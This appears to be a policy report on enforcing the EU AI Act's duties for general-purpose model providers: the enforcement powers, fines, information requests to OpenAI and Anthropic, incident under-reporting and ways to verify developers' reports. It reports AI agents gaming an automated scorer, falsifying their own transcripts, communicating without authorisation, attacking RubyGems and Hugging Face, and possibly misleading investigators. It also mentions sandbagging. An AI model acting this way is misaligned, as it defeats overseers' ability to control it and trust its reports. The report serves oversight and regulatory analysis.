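The amendment left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged and, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms, doesn't suspend or defer their duties as model providers. But it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, and instead requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need formal approval. The Commission therefore has one fewer way to give the Code of Practice legal weight for companies that haven't signed it.

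### Whether to change dates after adoption

The best argument for the postponement is that public bodies and standards organisations had failed to deliver what companies were waiting for. According to the amendment's preamble, late standards and late national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. A company that built its testing around its own reading of the law might have had to start again when the standard appeared. Some companies also need an approved body to assess their systems, and a country can't approve one before it has a notifying authority.

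The governments that were late had agreed to appoint authorities by August 2025, so it is awkward that they then used their own delay as a reason to postpone companies' duties. If this works, a government will have less reason to prepare for the next EU rule it dislikes. Critics on Parliament's civil liberties committee called the Commission's wider package a "deregulation initiative", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*.

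In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues that many of the problems with EU digital law come from uneven implementation and fragmented enforcement, which reopening the rules doesn't fix. She is writing mainly about data protection, but the point also applies to incident reporting, because a later date gives governments more time to appoint an authority but doesn't make them do it.

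Changing the date also created uncertainty. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but Parliament's committees approved the negotiated text only in June 2026, by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Companies that bet on a delay saved money that more careful ones had to spend on preparations they probably didn't need yet.

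The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final date on which the rules would start regardless. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around more easily. But if the standards are late again, pressure for another postponement will return in 2027.

Postponing the technical requirements was defensible, because companies need to know how accurate or secure a system has to be before they can build it. The case for delaying incident reports is much weaker, because a provider doesn't need a harmonised standard to report that its software has injured somebody, only a short form and an address to send it to. The legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for incident reporting by letting the AI Office receive reports for any country that hadn't yet named an authority.

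## Enforcing the duties against developers

The Commission's powers over developers range from informal talks to fines or the removal of a model from the European market. In the four months after 2 August 2026, the Commission used only one formal power, the request for information.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, had told the Commission in April that the draft needed "significant improvements".

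### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office usually starts by talking to a company. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't sufficient. The Act sets no fine for declining one of these talks, which began in 2025. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may hold before it sends a formal request or requires a measure. Under the procedural rules, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the time limit for imposing a fine.

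*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must warn of the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider can let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write. It can also ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline.

### Interviews and evaluations

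The AI Office can't compel anyone to give an interview about a model, though investigators often learn a lot by questioning the people who did the work. According to Mondaq, interviews and inspections of premises fall under the rules for AI systems that the Office alone supervises, such as products a developer builds on its own model. The Office might therefore be able to question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT, but would have to put questions about the underlying model in writing.

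People who work with providers can volunteer information through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the European Commission promises to treat that information confidentially. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

If the written answers aren't enough, the Commission can run its own tests on the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. A Commission decision sets the deadline and the kind of access, which can include the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

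The company can object to an expert who lacks independence. The Commission has to consider, among other things, whether the expert had a contract with any provider in the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert, which makes sense because few people who can test a frontier model have never worked with a developer.

### Required measures, restriction and recall

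Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to fulfil its duties on documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.

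The first of these powers covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore can't use it to order a developer to report an incident, although it can request the same information and fine the developer for failing to report. The omission matters more for safety measures, because the Commission can order better safeguards only after completing an evaluation, which takes time and staff.

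A provider can offer binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then declare that there are no further grounds for action. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law, which normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts.

The procedural rules let the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. This is the fastest of the strong powers, but it may be the easiest to challenge. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in an implementing regulation. The Act also allows fines for disobeying a measure "requested under Article 93", which may not cover interim measures.

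A recall works best for a model that customers reach through the provider's servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can retrieve every copy.

### Court review

A company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission act that binds it. The court checks whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure and assessed the facts properly. The act stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A request for information probably counts as binding, since a company can face a fine for ignoring it.

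| Power | Legal basis | Provider's main rights | Fine for refusing | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | None needed; Articles 91 and 93 for structured dialogue | To decline | No | None, as nothing binds the provider |
| Request for information | Article 91 | To know the purpose and ask for more time | Yes | Legality |
| Interview | Article 75a, for certain AI systems only | Not applicable to models | Not applicable to models | Not applicable to models |
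| Evaluation | Article 92 | To object to experts and have secrets protected | Yes | Legality |
| Measures, restriction or recall | Article 93 | To comment first, and to offer commitments on systemic risks | Yes | Legality |
| Interim measures | Article 5 of the procedural rules | To challenge the urgency and the apparent breach | Unclear | Legality |
| Fine | Article 101 | To see the preliminary findings and reply | Not applicable | Full, including the amount |

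### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information, answers it falsely, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. If T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, then:

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

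The two limits meet where 0.03 × T = €15 million, so T = €500 million. Below that turnover, the fixed amount is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The formula is hardest on developers with little revenue, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. It is easier on fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, a maximum fine based on the earlier figure is €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover.

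The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. Signatories can cite those commitments in their favour, but the commitments may count against a company that signed the Code and ignored it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but they must not share it with the company.

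Three weeks is a short time to answer technical findings about a frontier model, so it matters how readily the Commission grants extensions. The Commission itself has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or from the end of a continuing breach, and each request for information restarts that period. The total can't normally exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that appeals therefore risks paying more, at least in theory.

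### The requests of August 2026

In July, the Commission had not decided how to respond to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies were still supplying information, and officials said they would see whether they needed "to follow up more formally", according to a report on Euronext. A few weeks later, the AI Office sent its first requests for information.

Mätzler says that the Office sent the information requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman, that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, which may explain the confusion. The Commission confirmed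 the requests on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The exact date of 24 August rests on Mätzler's account, but it fits the other evidence.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raised the question of whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a company can decline a "simple" request about an AI system, but not one that the AI Office issues by formal decision. For models, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and states that the provider or its representative "shall supply" the information. Given this wording and the fine in Article 101 for failing to comply, the companies had to answer.

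The requests covered safety and security, including tests by outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release, as well as copyright and the public summary of training data. Mondaq writes that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary and had stayed out of the informal dialogues, while AFP and Borak give that number for all the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many frontier developers had to answer the safety questions.

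Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and that requests had also gone to Chinese companies. If Mondaq is right that many recipients had avoided the dialogues, the formal requests drew responses that earlier invitations had not. Nobody outside the Commission can yet judge the quality of the replies.

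### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen announced this three days later in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in Europe, and which models had behaved unexpectedly.

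Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This could complicate a fine, which requires intent or negligence, because a company might say it failed to report an incident only because it didn't know about it. The Commission could answer that it was negligent not to monitor agents that had already escaped once.

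Other reports give earlier dates for these questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in the Euronews report were security, external evaluation and monitoring, which match the August requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also cites people familiar with the matter who put the contact in October. There may have been an earlier exchange, but Virkkunen named the day herself, so her account is better evidence for the date of the November questions.

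Some coverage overstated how far enforcement had progressed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described the AI Office in October as already investigating the two companies. The Commission can open proceedings that may lead to a fine, but it had not announced any. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected it to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had announced no required measures or fines.

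If proceedings begin, the companies have two strong arguments. The first is that the exemption for research and testing may cover the incidents, although Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The second is that the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face took place before the article on fines began to apply on 2 August 2026, and EU law doesn't normally allow a penalty that wasn't available when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case over breaches that continued after that date, or over a misleading answer to its questions.

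### Companies based outside the EU

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The Commission can request information from the representative, who must supply it. But it cannot fine the representative, because Article 101 applies to providers, not their representatives.

National courts in the EU can help the Commission collect a fine from a company's European assets, but American or Chinese courts are unlikely to help collect the fine. This is a small problem with OpenAI or Anthropic, which have offices and many paying customers in Europe, and a much bigger one with a developer that publishes its weights from abroad and earns nothing in the EU.

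The Commission's stronger threat is to take a model off the European market, but a developer can also decide not to offer it there. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld the Llama models that can process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. European businesses then lose a useful product, and the AI Office may lose its right to reports about the model. Europe would still face some of the risk, because an agent running on an American server can attack a European one.

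Before its powers began, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to remarks by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier carried by KFGO. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the EU had not decided which of its offices would receive OpenAI's access. Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to ENISA. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models under the Act and fine a provider that refuses.

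Formal proceedings against American companies could increase tension with the United States, where July's fine against Google had already angered President Trump, Bloomberg notes. Google later changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, according to etailment. Virkkunen has pointed out that several American states are investigating the AI incidents, which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on American business.

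### The AI Office's staff

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The units for compliance and for the safety of advanced models had 71 people between them when enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). That would be an increase of more than half.

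The 71 people have more than 30 companies to question, so there are just over two people for each company. They also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, hold dialogues and prepare for evaluations, and one of the two units works on AI regulation more widely. A frontier developer can assign more lawyers and engineers than that to a single request. The Office can get help from the scientific panel's 60 experts, a lead scientific adviser and ENISA, but none of them can adopt a decision for it.

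Neither account of its staffing includes a budget, which matters because running and attacking a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on what providers tell it.

The Office seems to have enough staff to send questions and read the answers, but it may not have enough to evaluate several models and conduct two contested proceedings at once. It would do better to open one or two clear cases than many that it can't finish.

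### How long a first fine may take

The Commission takes similar steps to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against very large platforms. The first company it fined under that law was the social network X.

| Step | X under the Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request | 12 October 2023 | August 2026, if both received one then |
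| Proceedings opened | 18 December 2023 | Expected in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 (€120 million) | |

The case took almost 26 months from the first request to the fine. At the same pace, a company that received a request on 24 August 2026 would be fined in October 2028. This estimate is based on one case, and the comparison is imperfect because the first request to X was mainly about illegal content, while X was fined for its misleading blue checkmarks and its failures to open up advertising and other data. An AI case could take longer because the law is newer and the evidence more technical, or less time if the Commission only has to prove that a company gave a false answer.

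A case against TikTok went much faster. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over an app that paid users for watching videos, and threatened interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and that August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw them binding. For a dangerous AI model, a commitment within four months would be far more useful than a fine after two years. The AI Act and its procedural rules allow the same approach, provided the power to order interim measures is upheld if challenged.

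### Full escalation or cooperation

Uuk reports that in November the civil-society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the Commission to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the risk had changed sharply during 2026, when capable AI systems attacked European IT systems, and that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

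The Commission argues for cooperation on the grounds that dialogue helps providers improve how they assess and reduce risks. This is a good argument in the first years, because nobody has much experience judging whether a safety framework is adequate, and a company that expects a fine will let its lawyers decide what engineers may tell the AI Office. The Office is also small, so it needs most companies to comply willingly.

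During the year of cooperation from August 2025, some companies stayed out of the dialogues, and the Commission learned of several incidents from the press. Cooperation works best for questions that neither side can answer yet, such as how to test for a new capability. A company doesn't need a dialogue to learn that it must publish a training summary or answer a question truthfully. The Commission should enforce those duties strictly from the start, because breaches are easy to prove and proving them takes few staff.

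To remove a model from the market, the Commission would need strong evidence of danger, and losing its first such case in court could weaken the threat of removal for years. It should therefore evaluate a model before trying to remove it, except in an emergency. The incidents of 2026 justify beginning such an evaluation now, before the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic end.

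## Checking whether the reports are true and complete

Under the AI Act and the Code of Practice, a developer decides which risks its model poses and whether an event counts as a serious incident. It also runs most of the tests and writes the report. In November 2026, the open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use and evaluation results.

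Reporting can fail in three ways. A company may file nothing, as OpenAI did after its agents infiltrated RubyGems, though OpenAI may not have been required to report that. It may file something false, for example by overstating how well its safeguards work. Or it may not know the truth, because nobody noticed what a model did or because the logs are wrong. Fines discourage the first two failures, but they can't make a company report what it doesn't know.

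### How much goes unreported in other fields

Researchers need another source of information about the same events to measure how many reports are missing. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combines 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for harmful reactions to medicines, so that they could work out what share had never reached the official reporting system. The median share was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of specific severe reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. Canada's monitoring programme received reports on only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

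These figures probably overstate how much companies would underreport under a legal duty, because they come from systems that rely on busy doctors and nurses. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of reporting as voluntary.

Manufacturers of medical devices are a closer comparison, because American law requires them to report. A BMJ study of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 found that 13.6% were late, and that over two thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late or with missing, invalid*). Including reports with missing or invalid dates brings the total to nearly 30% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports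 were late or missing data*). The regulator can't tell whether a report with a missing date was late. The study covered only reports that arrived, so it can't show how many manufacturers never filed.

The GDPR sets the same deadline for reporting personal data breaches across the EU, but notification rates differ widely between member states. Companies in one country are unlikely to be that much more careless than those in another, so some of the difference probably comes from how they interpret the duty to report and whether they expect regulators to enforce it. A low number of reports may therefore mean that companies are failing to report breaches.

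### What made people report more

In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its incident reports under freedom of information law. The next year, it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. In 2001, parliament made reporting compulsory, banned officials from disclosing the reports and protected people from prosecution based on what they had reported. Pilots' reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

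Denmark changed three things at once, so the rise doesn't show which of them worked. But the fall after 1997 suggests that fear of exposure matters, and a Dutch case suggests that fear of prosecution does too. In 1998, an airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court didn't punish them, but controllers' incident reports fell by 50%, according to the aviation journalist Moxon.

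The Danish authority also showed people what it did with their reports. After reports revealed a risk of aircraft entering runways without permission, it ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for private aviation show 23 such cases in 2002, 52 in 2003 and nine in 2006. The increase in 2003 may be due to better reporting as much as to worse flying.

Independent detection also seems to help. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the American aviation regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%, so the regulator can learn of a bird strike even if the airline doesn't report it.

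Aviation's protections need some changes to work for AI. The Danish law protects individual pilots and controllers, but under the AI Act the company that may be at fault does the reporting. Similar protection makes most sense for an engineer who reports a problem to managers or the AI Office. Wei and Heim warn that a single system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people are less likely to report if they might be fined. The AI Office receives incident reports and also conducts investigations that can lead to fines, so it would be better to have separate staff handle near misses.

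The EU could also get more information from victims through a short public form, which would cost very little. Victims can notice an attack before the developer does, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. But the operator of a site such as DseWiki may not be able to use the AI Office's channels, which are for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model.

### Tests by outsiders and the Commission

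The Code requires companies to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a systemic-risk model. Samwald and colleagues list the access that evaluators may need, including the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators can find dangerous capabilities that the company missed or played down. But they only test the model they receive, so they won't find out about a recent incident or a stronger model that the company uses in-house.

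A company can go without outside evaluators if it started looking early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It can also go without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

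The reference model can be one released before the Code was published in July 2025, even if no outsider has ever tested it, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The company also makes the comparison itself, which is the weakness that outside evaluation is supposed to correct. However, the exception should rarely apply to a real advance in capability, because the new model's higher scores would disqualify it.

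After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful because the people most likely to contradict a Model Report need to know that they can publish.

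The Commission's own evaluations don't depend on the company's choice of evaluator. The Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about its planned test environments, according to etailment, but it hasn't said which versions of their models it will test. If the Commission repeats a company's tests and gets very different results, it has good evidence that the Model Report is wrong. If the results match, the model may still behave differently outside the test. The Code warns of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly during an evaluation.

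Article 90 of the Act lets the scientific panel alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. These alerts are most useful when a developer never notified the Commission about a model, because the panel can work from published research and test results. The panel can't demand a company's internal records itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

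### Whistleblowers, auditors and embedded evaluators

An employee can reveal things that no test of a model would show, such as an incident that managers left out of a report. EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act. But most employees of frontier developers work outside the EU, where European law may do little for somebody who loses their job for reporting a breach. Whistleblowers also can report only what they have noticed.

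Illinois law provides for annual audits, but it takes effect only in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will work. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the incidents engineers logged with those the company reported, and the company's written procedures with what employees did. Audits are therefore a good check for missing and false reports, but they are less useful for finding incidents that left no record. An auditor who is good at checking paperwork may also be unable to judge a safety test.

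In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could observe models during training and internal use, which the AI Office usually can't do. They might notice agents using an unauthorised message board before those agents attack anyone. But the pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on what the evaluators may see, whom they may tell and who can dismiss them. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep working there may also hesitate to criticise it.

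The Code already allows outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received for a test. Embedded evaluators would be much more useful to the regulator if they could also report their findings directly to the Office.

### Checking compute use

The Commission could check a provider's compute estimate by calculating it a different way. Suppose a provider estimates from its model's size and training data that it used 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for systemic risk. Its cloud supplier's records show that the provider used 10,000 H100 chips for 40 days. At the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the provider's estimate.

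The difference doesn't prove that the company lied. It may have used some of the chips for failed experiments or to serve customers, neither of which counts towards the threshold. But the Commission would know what to ask next. The method works best for large training runs. It also requires records that the company didn't write, and the Commission may have trouble getting these because many of the data centres are outside the EU. Even an accurate compute figure can't show whether a model is safe or whether the company reported its incidents.

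### The investigation at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

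OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

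They then checked whether their set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The AI Office could check a company's incident file the same way, as long as it has two separate sets of records to compare.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible. Earlier accounts had described the agents as trying to steal the answers to a test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also acknowledges the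 unauthorised communication. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work.

Agents had also tampered with roughly 7% of the transcripts, making it look in places as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more successful tampering might have left no trace. A developer that relies on such logs could file a false report in good faith.

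This finding is also a good reason to request more than the five random samples per evaluation that a Model Report must contain. If 7% of test runs include tampering, the chance that at least one of five random runs will include it is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. With 50 runs, the chance is about 97%. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample, and the Office should do so routinely.

The investigators couldn't establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. It also excluded events after 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes that they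 didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction.

METR had already set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI got only some of those things, and the Commission's powers have different gaps.

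| Access METR considers necessary | What the investigators got | Can the Commission require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Yes for a model on the market, disputed for one used only in-house |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps | Yes, with the same dispute |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | No, if the questions concern a model |
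| Searching the training data | No | Probably, as part of an evaluation |

Legislators should give the AI Office the power to interview a developer's employees about its models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, nine conversations with OpenAI employees helped the investigators understand how the company had assembled its data, which would be hard to learn through written questions. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong wanted the law to make companies submit to investigations once an incident is severe enough. Such a law would also remove the investigators' worry about being invited back.

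### The developers' objections

Outside checks can expose trade secrets. OpenAI withheld some information about how it had trained the main model, and let the investigators publish only 30 excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained over 100. The public still learned the main findings. It is therefore better to protect trade secrets by limiting what investigators publish than by limiting what they see. In an official investigation, the AI Office should settle disputes about redactions, because the company has an interest in the result.

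Developers can also argue that wider access makes a model's weights easier to steal, though evaluators often don't need a copy of them. The Code lets companies provide access through an interface, on their premises or on their own hardware, and requires evaluators to have appropriate security. The objection is stronger against the Commission's planned test environments. If the Commission stored several companies' models there, one break-in could expose them all, so it should test models on the developers' own servers where possible.

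The investigators used $400,000 of computing. That is a small expense for OpenAI, but similar costs would be a problem for a small developer or a public authority that investigates several incidents a year. The investigators also needed OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A regulator shouldn't have to rely on a developer's generosity, so the law should require large developers to supply the computing power for official evaluations. Small companies can already ask the AI Office for help under the Code.

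The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. If every developer suddenly needed several outside teams, many of those teams would be inexperienced. But the Code's exception for companies that can't find evaluators doesn't encourage anyone to train more of them. The AI Office could publish a list of qualified organisations and require companies to contact all of them before using the exception. While experts remain scarce, they should concentrate on serious incidents and on models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, where a mistake in the developer's own account could do the most harm.

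## Using a treaty: what states have reported when obliged to

Outside the EU, a binding regime would normally rest on a treaty. A treaty binds states, so each state would have to pass its own law obliging developers to report. The only binding AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which isn't in force and doesn't require any company to report. Older systems for disease, nuclear accidents, biological weapons, climate and tax give a better idea of what governments do once they have promised to report.

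### From signature to a duty on companies

Signing a treaty shows a government's support for it. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, explains that signing also has a small legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to collect or send any reports.

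Ratification is the act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. It often needs a vote in parliament, and ministries first have to work out which national laws must change. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a formal treaty. A government that signs in good faith may therefore never ratify.

A treaty's drafters choose how many states must agree to be bound before it enters into force. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents needed three states and was in force a month after its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs all 44 states named in one of its annexes and still isn't in force.

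When a state joins, it can also make a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. A government could join an AI treaty but exclude the article on incident reports, unless the treaty forbids this.

A state that joins a treaty needs a national law that names an authority, sets deadlines and penalises developers that don't report. Without one, developers have no legal duty to report. EU directives also depend on national laws, but the Commission can take a government to court for passing them late, and most treaties have no equivalent.

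Health regulations avoid some of these delays. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), they bind every member state that doesn't object within a set period, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that agree to it.

### How the Council of Europe treated companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It set up a committee in 2022 to negotiate a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members took part as observers.

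One of the hardest questions was whether the treaty should cover companies. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported on an American proposal to cover only public bodies and let each country choose whether to include its companies. Governments that want an exception normally have to declare it openly, and Euractiv noted that the proposal would spare them this embarrassment.

The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. The talks stalled in January 2024, after the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). SIIA, an American software industry association, also urged the US Secretary of State to reject binding standards for private industry, which it said would hand American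 regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" (*Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter*, 2024).

The American side largely won. Hoxtell (2025) gives several reasons in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews about the negotiations. Congress hadn't decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies but had little authority over companies. Many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred a weaker treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. They also had little to lose from a weaker treaty, since their own companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

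Companies soon saw that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and their attendance dropped after the July 2023 draft. Civil society organisations argued that most of the risks came from the private sector. But governments had admitted only states to the drafting group, whose documents were confidential.

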